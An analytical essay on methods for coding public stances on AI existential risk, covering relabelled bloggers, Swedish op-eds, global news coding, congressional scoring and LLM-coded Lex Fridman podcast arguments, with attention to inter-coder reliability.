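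In the latest statement, *Mistakes in financial economics*, Cowen (2026) told people who fear AI to buy put options, which pay out if a price falls below a set level and cost little when that level is far below today's price. He was answering the writer Tom Chivers, who thought AI would most likely boost the economy enormously but saw a "non-trivial tail risk" that it would kill everyone. Chivers concluded that betting against the market was pointless. Cowen replied that many of the bad scenarios include a period of great alarm, when the puts would pay off well before everyone died. He suggested spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on them as insurance. Few worriers do this, and Cowen suggested that they may sense, deep down, that "it really won't be that bad after all".

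"Partially disagrees" is the best label for Cowen's position, because he expects "some significant costs" from AI and has not said outright that misaligned AGI is a minor risk. A stricter coder could choose "explicitly disagrees". Either way, "ambivalent" was probably a mild misreading from the start, since he has remained unalarmed even as his reasons have changed since 2022.

Cowen also proposes ignoring what people write and classifying them by what they bet against. He says your short positions "reveal your true soul". In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, Yglesias (2026) answered that the investment advice he had received from people worried about AI safety was mostly bullish, such as "buy Nvidia", and had paid off well. Cowen had already ruled out that kind of evidence, arguing that long positions earn normal returns even when the investor's theory is completely wrong.

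But not buying puts is weak evidence too. If a suitable crash has a 2% chance each year, a year's puts must pay 50 times their cost to break even, and a frightened investor may find them too expensive. Anyone who expects no market panic before the catastrophe has no reason to buy them.

### deBoer and Krishnan broke their silence

In 2022, Demaree classed Freddie deBoer, a Marxist who writes about US politics, as a writer for whom AI risk was off-topic. *Why so little AI risk on rationalist-adjacent blogs?* mentions only that deBoer thought AI would disrupt the economy. ChatGPT came out later that year, and deBoer soon wrote a great deal about AI.

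deBoer (2024), in *Our Dystopian AI Future Isn't Skynet*, wrote that he had been expressing scepticism about the "world-altering power" of large language models since ChatGPT's debut. The rest of the headline predicts a "For You" algorithm stomping on a human face forever. This is a gloomy view of AI that leaves out the existential catastrophe, and a coder who relied on sentiment would probably have counted him among the worried.

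*To Learn to Live in a Mundane Universe*, a later essay by deBoer, is more explicit. It replies to Scott Alexander in a dispute over whether we live in extraordinary times, and it mentions the PlayStation 5 Pro, so it dates from autumn 2024 at the earliest. Most of it is about hope. deBoer argues that everyday life changed far more between about 1870 and 1970 than it has since, and that people who expect AI to lift them out of ordinary life have "very naked psychological needs". Alexander had estimated that about 35% of all growth in total factor productivity, a measure of how efficiently an economy turns labour and capital into output, took place within deBoer's lifetime. deBoer is willing to accept the figure but still thinks progress has slowed.

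DeBoer mentions the danger of AI only in one parenthesis, where he says that "AI doomerism" depends on consciousness, superintelligence and ill intent emerging from language models, an idea that he says most researchers on those models "dismiss as nonsense". This is a poor description of the argument. Carlsmith's version, for example, requires systems that can plan and that understand the value of power, but they don't have to be conscious or malicious. The coder should still record deBoer's stance as explicit disagreement, however weak his reasoning. This is another label based on a passing remark, but here the rest of the essay supports it.

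deBoer has since offered Alexander a bet. As Kling, in *AI and the Economy*, quotes it, the economy will remain basically "normal" through February 2029, judged by measures such as unemployment, GDP, wages and inequality. deBoer chose them because "AGI" and "the Singularity" are too vague to settle a bet. The wager, made in early 2026, is hard to square with his earlier remark about disruption, unless he was thinking of a later date. It also says little about extinction. Somebody could expect an ordinary economy until 2029 and a catastrophe in 2040.

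Rohit Krishnan, a venture capitalist, was one of the three writers whose silence surprised Demaree. In April 2022 he had mentioned AGI risk as something a grant-maker might fund, without endorsing or criticising the idea. He discussed the subject directly in *Betting on AI risk*, an essay on his blog Strange Loop Canon. He probably wrote it after the survey, since he jokes in it about asking "our current AGI" a question.

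Krishnan considers how an investor might trade on the end of the world. One design is a "Perennial AI Doom Swap", in which the buyer pays premiums continuously and receives a payout if a defined event occurs. Another divides the danger into layers, as banks do with bundles of loans. Misuse of AI would be the first layer to absorb losses, biological risk the next, and societal collapse the last. Someone worried about AI could also stake their reputation instead of money by making specific public predictions.

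None of this commits Krishnan to a view on how likely doom is. He has now written about the topic, but the designs alone don't justify a new label.

### The labels side by side

Mowshowitz is the control case, since nobody doubted his label, and he still plainly thinks that AI might kill everyone. Demaree remarked in 2022 that even Mowshowitz devoted very few posts to AI risk. By September 2026 he was complaining that the week didn't have enough days for all the posts he needed to publish. *AI 185 Preference Cascade* (2026) is part of his weekly series, which at one issue a week would have started in early 2023.

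In the June 2022 correction, Nintil's author also wrote that one reason to write about AI risk would be to support the view that "this is a serious problem". That doesn't rank the risk, but Jacob Falkovich's statement didn't either, and Demaree accepted it as agreement, so by that lenient standard Nintil's author agrees.

Kelsey Piper gets no new label. A reader's comment in The Argument, an online magazine, disputes Piper's example of a non-programmer using AI to modify a game. The exchange is about what AI can do and doesn't establish Piper's view of existential risk.

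| Writer | 2022 label | Later statement | New label | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aaronson | Partially disagrees | September 2026: Yudkowsky was right about the greatest challenge | Explicitly agrees | Changed view |
| Nintil | Explicitly disagrees | June 2022: withdrew endorsement of a sceptical argument | Explicitly agrees (weak evidence) | Changed view on reflection |
| Cowen | Explicitly ambivalent | August 2026: AI will have costs but "won't be that bad" | Partially disagrees | First label misread him |
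| deBoer | No opinion, off-topic | Autumn 2024 or later: the case for doom lacks rigour | Explicitly disagrees | Silent, then spoke |
| Krishnan | No opinion, surprisingly | Undated: ways to bet on AI risk | None assigned | Spoke, but stance unclear |
| Mowshowitz | Explicitly agrees, with original analysis | September 2026: AI might well kill everyone | Unchanged | – |
| Piper | Explicitly agrees | No statement on existential risk to compare | None assigned | – |

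Four of the five writers with a new verdict have moved to a different category. The comparison deliberately started with doubtful cases and with people who had written a lot since, so 80% is not a reliable estimate of how many such labels go wrong within four years. At least 4 of the 21 labels, or 19%, no longer describe the writer.

The totals barely show these changes. Putting the four new labels into Demaree's table raises the number who agree from six to eight. The totals for disagreement stay the same, although two of the five people are different. Cowen replaces Aaronson among the three who partially disagree, and deBoer replaces Nintil among the two who explicitly disagree.

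### What the silence meant

Demaree did not suspect the off-topic writers of disagreeing, but deBoer, who was one of them, became one of the firmest sceptics in the sample. He may have had no settled opinion in June 2022, or he may have had one and seen no reason to publish it. His silence is consistent with either, so a coder who marked him as neutral would have invented a view for him.

People who say nothing about AI risk may also be worried about it. Mowshowitz's title refers to a preference cascade, in which people who have kept an opinion to themselves begin to voice it once they see others doing so. He thought this was happening in September 2026, and that people "finally were admitting" that AI might well kill everyone. He also thought Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, with a public warning, had greatly intensified the cascade. A commenter on Demaree's post had suggested a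 reason for such silence in 2022, saying that forecasting doomsday tends to hurt a writer socially and with their audience.

Mowshowitz has argued for years that AI is dangerous, and would naturally like to think that many people secretly agreed. But the same surge of public worry could also have happened without any concealment, as in Aaronson's account, if people who had been unconvinced changed their minds when the news changed. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher would need a record of what people thought privately before they spoke publicly, such as old emails or an anonymous survey.

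Without such a record, a coder should treat silence as missing data and show how much the result depends on it. After the relabelling, seven of Demaree's 21 writers still have no stated view. Agreement with the target statement is 8 of 21 (38%) if none of the seven accepts it, and 15 of 21 (71%) if all of them do. Coding them as neutral would hide that range.

### How long a label lasts

The labels in this sample stayed accurate for very different lengths of time. Mowshowitz's has been accurate since December 2017, nearly nine years. Cowen has remained unalarmed for more than four years, even though he gave up one of his main reasons for it. Nintil's endorsement of the sceptical argument lasted only a year.

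Some of this was predictable, since Mowshowitz had argued his position at length and Nintil had only an annotated link. Alongside the label, a coder can record how fully the writer argued the position, the date of the passage, and anything the writer says would change their mind.

A label's age matters less than what has happened since it was assigned. A label from 2019 might have been safe to use in 2021, but one from early 2022 predates ChatGPT, and one from early 2026 predates the events that Aaronson says settled the question for him. deBoer's wager sets a date for reviewing his label. If the economy stops looking normal before February 2029, anyone who has classified him as a sceptic should check his latest writing.

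## Op-eds and news coded by topic and type of risk

While Demaree classified people, most larger studies of public commentary sort texts into fixed categories such as "regulation", "economy" or "existential risk". The resulting counts measure how often people write about human extinction, but not necessarily whether they expect it, because texts by believers and sceptics can fall into the same category.

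### Seventy-four Swedish op-eds

In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) studied how the Swedish debate on AI had changed since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and who was leading it. They searched a press archive for opinion pieces published between January 2000 and October 2023 that contained "AI" or "artificial intelligence" in Swedish or English, and found 318. They kept the 74 they judged to be really about AI and excluded the rest, such as an article on defence research that merely listed AI next to robotics and cyber security.

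Three academics, from economics, computer science and political science, divided up the 74 texts. The researchers had already removed the writers' names and affiliations. For each text, the coder wrote a one-sentence summary, chose a one- or two-word label, picked a risk category and explained the choice. The categories were "no risk", "short-term risk" (concrete present-day problems) and "long-term risk" (hypothetical scenarios, existential threats or both). A risk counted only if it was part of the core argument, so a passing mention of extinction would not qualify.

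The coders put 11 op-eds (15%) under long-term risk, 31 (42%) under short-term risk and 32 (43%) under no risk. Op-eds on short-term risk increased sharply after ChatGPT's release, and those on long-term risk increased more modestly.

The smallest category's name, "long-term", is misleading because the category includes worries about the near future. The researchers' example is an op-ed of 18 February 2023 in the newspaper Göteborgs-Posten, which accused the leading AI companies of playing Russian roulette. It argued that techniques like those behind ChatGPT were only a small step from AGI and therefore a major existential risk. Bruinsma and colleagues found it difficult to set strict time limits, because op-ed writers are rarely that specific. In practice, the coders separated dangers by whether people can already observe them.

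| Who wrote the op-eds | Long-term | Short-term | No risk | Sum of the three | Total given for the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | 8 | 14 | 9 | 31 | 31 |
| Industry | 1 | 6 | 9 | 16 | 15 |
| Industry and academia together | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| NGOs | 0 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 10 |
| Politicians | 0 | 3 | 9 | 12 | 14 |
| All | 11 | 31 | 32 | 74 | 74 |

Politicians and NGOs wrote none of the long-term pieces, and Bruinsma and colleagues concluded that academics, not politicians, were leading the debate. However, the counts don't add up to the totals given for each group. Two of the politicians' op-eds and one from an NGO are missing, while the two groups that include industry have three too many between them. If someone entered those three under the wrong group, politicians or NGOs may have written some of the long-term pieces.

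The researchers also broke the academics down by discipline. This breakdown has 53 entries, more than the number of op-eds by academics, so it probably counts some co-written pieces more than once. None of the 15 computer science entries was long-term, and 13 were short-term. Mathematics had four long-term entries out of five, economics three out of six and philosophy three out of five. One mathematician wrote all four long-term mathematics pieces, out of 11 long-term pieces in the whole study. Without those four, the long-term share falls from 15% to 10%.

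The count shows only that Swedish computer scientists wrote about topics other than existential risk. They may have rejected the idea, but an expert on biased training data has a good reason to write an op-ed about that subject, whatever they think about extinction.

Bruinsma and colleagues report no inter-coder agreement, apparently because they split the texts among three coders and so had none to report. If each text has only one reader, the other coders can't catch mistakes, and differences between the coders' habits end up in the data, although the team expected using three coders to make the results more valid. Coders could easily differ in how they apply the rule about the core argument. Moving three op-eds into or out of the long-term category would change its share to 19% or 11%.

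### Where a dismissal ends up

One of the 74 op-eds was "Skrämsel om AI döljer de verkliga problemen" ("Scaremongering about AI hides the real problems"). Göteborgs-Posten published it on 24 February 2023, six days after the piece about Russian roulette. Moa Johansson, one of the study's researchers, co-wrote the op-ed, so another coder classified it. The study doesn't report which category that coder chose.

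Judging by the title, its writers wanted readers to take catastrophic predictions less seriously. The scheme has no category for that. A coder who concentrated on "the real problems" would choose short-term risk, which also includes an article about racial bias in police facial recognition. One who thought the main point was that people exaggerate the danger might choose no risk, which also includes an op-ed urging Sweden to invest in its data economy. A coder who went strictly by subject could choose long-term risk, which also includes the kind of article the writers were complaining about.

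The 63 op-eds outside the long-term category therefore can't all be counted as rejecting existential risk, or all as indifferent to it. Some writers may have argued against it, and others may never have thought about it.

The topic labels are an unreliable way to find op-eds about long-term risk. Bruinsma and colleagues combined the coders' 36 labels into 12 groups, the largest of which were ethics (16 op-eds), regulation (10) and risk (9). Only 6 of the 9 op-eds in the risk group were about long-term risk, and another 5 on that subject were in other groups. Someone who used the "risk" label to find writers worried about extinction would have missed almost half of them and included three op-eds about other dangers.

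The same kind of dismissal is common in English. *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on how the public arena handles risk, quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that said "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" and called for serious discussion of "actual risks" instead. That wording strongly suggests that the editorial's writers didn't consider extinction an actual risk, but what they explicitly called for was a change in what people discuss.

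A topic label can mislead when a text dismisses existential risk at length. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) is entirely about existential risk and responds to two 2025 publications, the scenario "AI 2027" and Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Coding by topic would put all three in the same category, even though the paper argues that the story of an imminent superintelligent takeover diverts attention from the concentration of economic and computing power. It classifies job losses and concentrated power as "observable" risks and misaligned superintelligence as "speculative".

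The Swedish coders drew nearly the same line between short-term and long-term risk. Their definition of long-term risk included the word "hypothetical", which critics often use to describe the danger. People who think the evidence for misalignment is already strong would object to the category itself.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tests one of the critics' arguments, that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. In three online experiments, 10,800 participants saw headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, about its immediate effects on society or about its benefits. Participants were much more concerned about the immediate risks than the existential ones, and the alarming headlines did not distract them from present harms. This is good evidence against the argument, at least for the short-term effect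 of headlines on the public, but it has no bearing on whether AI could cause extinction. A useful codebook would therefore have separate labels for "talking about extinction does harm" and "extinction is unlikely", since a writer can believe either without the other.

### Existential risk in the world's news

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, coded much more material, which included news as well as opinion. They used 41 keywords, such as "chatbot" and "facial recognition", to collect links to more than 1.2 million English-language articles published between January 2022 and October 2024. They kept only articles from national news outlets with a political bias rating, but couldn't retrieve most of these because of paywalls and dead links. The final set had 42,853 articles from 27 countries, with about 43% from the United States and none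 from Latin America.

OpenAI's GPT-4o then picked out articles that described an effect of AI and summarised each negative impact in one sentence, which produced 47,731 summaries from 16,312 articles. Two of the researchers separately coded 1,060 of these summaries, developing the categories as they went, and their agreement was very high (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.97). GPT-4o then applied the categories to the remaining summaries.

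Existential risk, defined as the possible extinction of humanity or collapse of civilisation, made up 3.5% of the impacts that GPT-4o coded and 3.6% of those that the researchers coded by hand. It appeared in 7.2% of the articles that contained a negative impact. This share is higher because articles contained about three impacts on average, so a story about job losses, deepfakes and extinction counts as an article with existential risk even though only one of its three impacts is existential. Existential risk appeared in about 2.8% of all 42,853 articles. Societal risks, such as job losses and political manipulation, appeared in 50.6% of the articles with a negative impact.

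GPT-4o identified existential impacts fairly well. In the hand-coded sample, it found 36 of the 38, but a quarter of the items it labelled existential belonged in other categories. If its error rates were the same throughout, about 2.7% of all impacts would be existential, though 38 cases are too few for a precise correction.

The instructions printed in the paper also mistakenly define "existential threats" as inequalities in access to AI, a definition apparently copied from the ethics category above it. If GPT-4o received the same text, it must have relied mainly on the category's name, since it still found 36 of 38.

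Regional differences were modest. Existential risk appeared in 9.0% of articles in Europe and the Middle East and 6.7% in North America, and Africa had the lowest share. Outlets with a right-wing bias mentioned it more often than left-wing ones, at 9.1% against 6.8%. The share reached 23.1% for right-wing outlets in Oceania, but Allaham and colleagues had very few articles from them. Three articles out of 13 would give that percentage.

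None of these figures measures stance. The researchers asked GPT-4o to list negative impacts, so if a reporter quotes one scientist who fears extinction and three who think the idea is absurd, the summary would probably include the fear and omit the objections. They did not ask the model to record who made a claim or whether anyone disputed it. We therefore can't tell from these figures whether right-wing outlets mention extinction more often because they take it seriously or because they ridicule it.

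### What 57 interviews added

Allaham and colleagues needed people to define the categories. Topic models find groups of related words on their own, so they can cover even more text. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) applied one to 371,312 newspaper articles from 2018 to mid-2024 and about 1.4 million tweets posted by verified accounts up to April 2023. From each article, it used only the text within two sentences of an AI-related term, about 84 words on average.

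Their method represents each word as a point in a space where words with similar uses lie close together. It then finds directions in that space to serve as topics, and the researchers name each topic by looking at the words nearest to it. For the "Existential Risk" topic in the tweets, those words were "take over", "destroy", "utopia", "singularity" and "wipe out". A newspaper topic named "X-risk Campaigns" included "doomsday" and "autonomous weapons".

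Such a model barely distinguishes "AI will wipe us out" from "AI will never wipe us out." "Utopia" is among the nearest words, which suggests that the topic also mixes people's greatest hopes with their greatest fears. Anthis and colleagues describe the topics as building blocks that people combine for their own purposes, not as opinions. For example, an entrepreneur might connect computer chips with a new industrial revolution, while a critic might connect them with environmental damage or uncontrolled AI.

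To learn how people used these ideas, the researchers interviewed AI professionals found through LinkedIn events, 30 in mid-2021 and 27 in 2023. Thirteen took part both times, so the 57 interviews were with 44 people. The interviews revealed a dispute about whether to slow AI down or speed it up, which the researchers treat as the main moral debate about AI.

A few of the reasons people gave would be hard to find in published commentary. One participant, Sergio, said that words such as "catastrophic" made him "switch off completely" because he couldn't take them seriously. He was not disputing the evidence or the probability, and someone who stops listening when he hears alarming words is unlikely to write an essay on the subject. Richard saw no need to keep discussing ethics because his own were already "covered". Many of those who wanted AI to develop freely avoided moral questions in this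 way, rather than weighing the dangers and finding them small.

Those who did discuss the moral issues tended to emphasise either benefits or risks. The worries the researchers report from the cautious side were mostly about racial bias, environmental damage and the power of large technology companies. Wanting to slow AI down is therefore poor evidence that a person expects an existential catastrophe.

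The interviews can't show how common these attitudes are. The participants were English speakers who were probably more active in AI networks than most of their colleagues, and half of them lived in the United States. One researcher coded all 49 hours of recordings. Anthis and colleagues defend this as normal in sociology and warn against demanding inter-coder agreement from interpretive research. That is reasonable for a study meant to discover attitudes, but counting them would require a second coder.

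### Narratives that include a position

Researchers can also start from the positions in a debate. Fabrizio Gilardi and four colleagues did this in a 2024 article in *Nature Human Behaviour*. Hertie School's *Anita Gohdes* (2024), an announcement by a co-author's university, describes their four narratives:

- **Existential risk:** future AI could escape human control, with consequences as bad as human extinction.
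- **Effective accelerationism:** AI should develop quickly, because its benefits outweigh risks that are minimal.
- **Real, immediate societal risks:** present problems such as deepfakes, environmental damage and unequal access deserve priority over speculative ones.
- **Balanced risks:** governments should deal with both existential and immediate risks.

These categories come much closer to measuring stance. The Swedish op-ed about scaremongering would fit easily into the third, and a coder could distinguish it from an article on facial recognition that never mentions extinction. Gilardi and colleagues also found that 46% of news articles on generative AI were negative, but this figure measures sentiment rather than stance, since an article in any of the four narratives except accelerationism could easily be negative.

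Each narrative still combines several claims. An accelerationist in this scheme both wants faster progress and considers the risks minimal. In 2017 Scott Aaronson mildly favoured superintelligence arriving sooner but was beginning to worry about it, so he would have fitted only half the description. A writer who expects AI research to stall, and therefore sees neither great benefits nor great dangers, has no obvious place in the scheme.

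*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) uses three similar groups, without the balanced one, and examines one text from each. The texts are MIRI's *The Problem* for existential risk, Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* for accelerationism, and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) for critical AI scholarship, which concentrates on present injustice. The paper compares what kind of future each text describes, who gains and loses in it, how AI fits into the history of technology, and how much control people have over the outcome.

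Oldenburg and Papyshev chose the texts because they already knew which group each belonged to, so the exercise explains the positions but doesn't test whether a coder could recognise them. DAIR's text would be the hardest to code because they find neither dread of extinction nor enthusiasm for AI-driven growth in it. In the text, DAIR argues that communities should be able to refuse harmful systems. A coder who had only this text would have to code it as taking no stance on existential risk, even though DAIR had publicly criticised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development and asked for more attention to present harms.

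### Scoring members of Congress

The Swedish op-eds end in October 2023, and politicians have said more about AI since then, at least in the United States. In *What Washington says about AGI*, a post from July 2025 or later, the pseudonymous LessWrong user zroe1 tried to classify every member of Congress. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched the web for each member's public statements. GPT-4o then scored how seriously the member took AGI, how concerned they were about existential risk and how much they focused on competition with China. The project cost a few hundred dollars. *Why They Disagree* shows that language models can code podcasts in a similar way.

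About 20 members of Congress appeared to take AGI seriously, with no obvious difference between the parties. The scores on existential risk looked mostly like noise, although most of the members with the highest scores were Democrats. Claude found no substantial quotations on AI from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress, and zroe1 left them out of the graphs, which was better than scoring them as unconcerned.

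Unlike a topic label, a concern score is meant to measure stance, but it ranges only from little concern to a lot. The China scale, which zroe1 published in full, gives a zero both to members who never mention China in connection with AI and to those who consider it irrelevant. If the existential risk scale worked the same way, a senator who had called extinction a fantasy would have scored the same as one who had talked only about copyright.

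Some of the quotations printed in the post are also weak evidence of what the member believes:

- Representative Debbie Wasserman Schultz reported that experts call AI an existential threat, and added, "We might want to listen."
- Representative Don Beyer thought that even a 1-in-1,000 chance of the end of humanity was too much to ignore. This shows concern, but is compatible with a p(doom) of 0.1%.
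- Senator Mike Rounds was worried about "bad guys" who use AI to create pandemics, which is misuse and not misalignment.
- Representative Dan Crenshaw was "maybe safety-pilled", with no quotation at all, because he had recorded a podcast with Yudkowsky in 2023.

zroe1 checked many of the quotations and found very few errors, and also looked at some of the scores, which seemed reasonable but noisy. Because the post prints the evidence, readers can disagree with the labels, as they could with Demaree's.

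A journalist attempted something similar in NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI*, whose full headline calls the results "strikingly partisan". This doesn't necessarily contradict zroe1, because feelings about AI include views on jobs, regulation and the technology industry, and the parties could divide sharply over those while being equally unsure about extinction.

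News reports about politicians can also mislead a coder. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Representative Min's office, describes a congressional discussion that took a turn "toward the existential". The first three worries in the article are federal workers who put sensitive data into chatbots, AI-generated pornography of real people, and military AI that refuses to kill, none of which is an existential risk.

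Senator Bernie Sanders is easier to classify, but only because of what he did later. In *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*, from his office, he asks whether AI is "an existential threat to human control of the planet", alongside questions about data centres and robot soldiers. zroe1 counted him as concerned because he remarked that the fear of AI running the world was "not quite so outrageous" as people had thought. In September 2026, Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), he was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban.

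## Language models as coders of podcasts and posts

zroe1 had one model give each member of Congress a score. *Why They Disagree*, which Özgecan Koçak, Phanish Puranam and Nghi Truong released in December 2025 and revised in September 2026, also records the argument behind each label. The researchers used language models to find out why guests on the Lex Fridman podcast disagree about AI. Fridman interviews scientists, executives and writers, often for two or three hours, so guests have time to give their reasons.

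### From an interview to a label

The revised study covers episodes 1 to 493. The models process each one in stages:

1. Divide the transcript into segments of roughly 10 to 20 minutes, each on one broad theme.
2. Summarise what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI, leaving out Fridman's own remarks.
3. Extract the guest's conclusions from the summary, along with the premises that support each one.
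4. Label every premise as a fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgement.
5. Assign each conclusion to one or more topics and label it optimistic, neutral or pessimistic on each.

For most of these tasks, two "worker" models, one from DeepSeek and one from Anthropic, give separate answers. A third model, the integrator, compares the two answers and either picks one or writes its own.

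Leaving Fridman out keeps the models from attributing the host's opinions to a guest. Summarising first can lose detail, though. In the December 2025 version, the models that chose the final label were given the extracted conclusion and its premises, not the guest's own words, so if a summary dropped a joke or a "probably", no later step could restore it.

The models also supply premises that guests leave unstated, assuming that people are trying to be coherent. In the December 2025 version, about 96% of the arguments contained at least one unstated premise, and guests had left more than 90% of the value judgements unstated. Filling these gaps is often harmless, since few people need to explain that human extinction would be bad, but it can make a rambling answer look like a worked-out position.

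### Opposed labels and compatible claims

The models found 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic (51%), 87 optimistic (42%) and 16 neutral (8%). Neutral labels were much more common across all topics, at 20%. Each conclusion counts equally in these percentages, so guests who gave more conclusions have more weight.

Two people with opposite labels don't necessarily disagree. The researchers therefore paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones on the same topic and used the models to judge whether one speaker could hold both. If so, the pair did not count as a real disagreement. On existential risk, 7,526 of 9,182 pairs (82%) counted as real disagreements. The figure was 37% for jobs and 26% for human relationships, where a person can easily believe both that robots will comfort lonely pensioners and that chatbots will manipulate teenagers.

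Existential risk probably scored higher because it comes closer to being a single question. Even so, 1,656 of its opposed pairs were compatible.

The result depends heavily on the test for disagreement. The December 2025 version also counted a pair as a disagreement if the supporting premises conflicted, even when the conclusions did not. Under that test, the models classified 96% of pairs on existential risk and 93% of pairs on jobs as disagreements. The figure for jobs fell to 37% in the later version, though the new test may not explain the whole drop because that version also has more episodes and assigns topics differently.

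A single label per person would also hide mixed views. Pairing 87 optimistic conclusions with 106 pessimistic ones gives 9,222 combinations, and the researchers left out 40 because both conclusions came from the same speaker. At least one guest therefore drew both optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about existential risk, and a coder who had to choose one label would have discarded one side of that guest's view. The number of such guests may be small, since one person with five optimistic conclusions and eight pessimistic ones would account for all 40 pairs.

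The models coded a single remark by the roboticist Sergey Levine as optimistic about extinction risk and pessimistic about the reliability of AI. The two codes are compatible, because a person may think AI works too badly to trust and also doubt that it will kill everyone. A coder using one scale for "attitude to AI" would have had to choose between them or call Levine neutral.

### LeCun and Yampolskiy

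The researchers' main example compares Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control a superintelligence. LeCun concluded that scenarios in which superintelligence suddenly escapes control and wipes out humanity are implausible. The models listed 12 premises for this, including that progress will be gradual, that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate, and that society will improve its safeguards over time, as engineers did with jet engines. Yampolskiy concluded that superintelligence poses overwhelming and probably catastrophic risks that people can't adequately control. The models listed 31 premises for this, including that a single failure could be fatal and that no test can rule out deception.

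Taken alone, the two conclusions are compatible, since someone could reject the sudden takeover and still expect a slow catastrophe that nobody manages to stop. LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree in their premises. The models searched for the earliest conflict that did not depend on another one, and identified it as whether engineers can control advanced AI through design. LeCun thinks they can, while Yampolskiy thinks it is fundamentally impossible.

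The December 2025 version classed this as a disagreement about facts, although nobody can look up the answer. The researchers define a "fact" as anything a speaker asserts about the present or past without giving a cause. Another coder could reasonably call both claims forecasts.

The models repeated the search for the first conflict across the other disagreeing pairs:

| Type of premise | Share of premises (revised version) | Share of first conflicts (revised version) | Share of first conflicts (December 2025) |
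|---|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 29% | 40% | 37% |
| Forecasts | 11% | 26% | 27% |
| Facts | 39% | 19% | 19% |
| Value judgements | 17% | 11% | 1% |
| Definitions | 5% | 4% | 17% |

In both versions, about two thirds of the disagreements started with causes or forecasts. The smaller categories were less stable, with value judgements going from 1% to 11% and definitions from 17% to 4%. The low figures for values may also be partly due to the method. The models supplied most of the moral premises in the December version, and when they add "human extinction is bad" to both sides, the two sides can't disagree about it.

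Some disputes did not fit any of the five types. The chemist Lee Cronin and the philosopher Nick Bostrom disagreed over whether anyone can validly assign probabilities to existential outcomes. The integrator labelled this dispute "epistemological", a type outside the five, and the researchers changed the label to a value judgement. They made only 11 such changes on existential risk, too few to affect the totals, but a study of p(doom) would need a separate category for people who think no valid probability can be assigned.

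In an adversarial collaboration, people on opposite sides work together to find the source of their disagreement. Researchers can ask them which premise they would give up first, which isn't possible with a podcast guest.

### Checking the podcast labels

All three models gave the same answer on whether a pair really disagreed in 86.4% of cases for existential risk, 75.7% for jobs and 73.1% for relationships. The integrator was not an independent coder because it received the workers' answers, so these figures are best read as agreement between the two workers. They also need correcting for chance, since two coders who each find disagreement in 82% of pairs will match on about 70% by luck. Kappa, which makes this correction, is about 0.54 for existential risk, 0.48 for jobs and 0.30 for relationships, much less impressive than the raw percentages.

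The workers found it harder to identify the premises behind a disagreement. On existential risk, both found the same conflict 74.2% of the time but traced it to exactly the same premises only 59.9% of the time.

Two human reviewers independently checked 200 extracted arguments and found no invented content. Neither had any reservations about 196 of them.

The researchers report no such test of the optimistic, neutral and pessimistic labels, and the revised study's table of reliability figures has no row for them. In the December 2025 version, all three models agreed on 81% of the labels, and the researchers manually reviewed the one conclusion where the integrator had rejected both workers' answers. If the labels were split as they are in the revised version, 81% agreement implies a kappa of about 0.7, which is respectable but only measures how well the models agree with each other. If both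 workers tend to label a confident tone as optimistic, they will agree on the same wrong label.

The label "optimistic" is also an imprecise proxy for stance on existential risk. A guest can be optimistic and still accept that the risk is real, for example by saying that AI could kill everyone but that researchers will probably prevent it.

Several of the study's other findings depend on these labels. In the revised version, industry leaders were more likely than academics to draw optimistic conclusions, and the odds of a pessimistic conclusion were about 47% higher after ChatGPT came out. In the December 2025 version, profession did not predict optimism. Between versions, the researchers added episodes and changed how they grouped professions and topics, so it is hard to know which change produced the different result. Without human labels, it is also hard to know which version is more accurate.

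### Models compared with human coders

Evidence from other subjects suggests that language models' labels could well be decent. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) repeated yes-or-no coding tasks from 14 political science studies, using 100 texts from each. Thirteen language models, 165 crowd workers and the three researchers followed the same instructions. The researchers did not discuss difficult cases, because that would have given them information the models lacked.

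Apart from one older, weaker model, the models agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with each other. Crowd workers did substantially worse. The models tended to disagree on the same texts as the researchers, and clearer instructions increased agreement for both. So when a model and a student disagree about a blog post, the model may not be at fault, because the post or the codebook may be ambiguous.

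This is strong evidence that a good model can replace one attentive human coder on simple tasks. It doesn't show that either the coder or the model is right, since both can misread a text in the same way. A yes-or-no task also avoids the hardest decision in coding AI risk, which is how to classify someone who partly agrees.

People do much worse on that kind of decision. In *Beyond Polarization* (2026), four graduate students labelled 40 statements as opposing, neutral or supporting, and all four agreed on only 15 of them. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.56 with the categories treated as ordered. *Beyond Polarization* also compared the model and each student with the consensus of the other three students. The model tied with or beat the student in 94% of comparisons.

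Smaller models can still agree with human coders less than the coders agree with each other. For *A Longitudinal, Multinational, and Multilingual Corpus of News Coverage* (2026), two people and phi-4, a small model from Microsoft, coded 150 sentences from reporting on the war in Ukraine. The two people reached a kappa of 0.77 with each other, but 0.62 and 0.58 with the model.

The closest parallel to coding podcasts is *Disagreement is Disappearing on U.S. Cable Debate Shows* (2025). The researchers trained a model to label exchanges between hosts and guests as agreement, disagreement or neutral, then applied it to 21,000 episodes. The model was right 89% of the time on a test set that two of them had checked by hand. But the test examples came from material already filtered for consensus, so ordinary television is probably harder to label. Even at 89% accuracy, about 230,000 of the 2.13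 million labels would be wrong.

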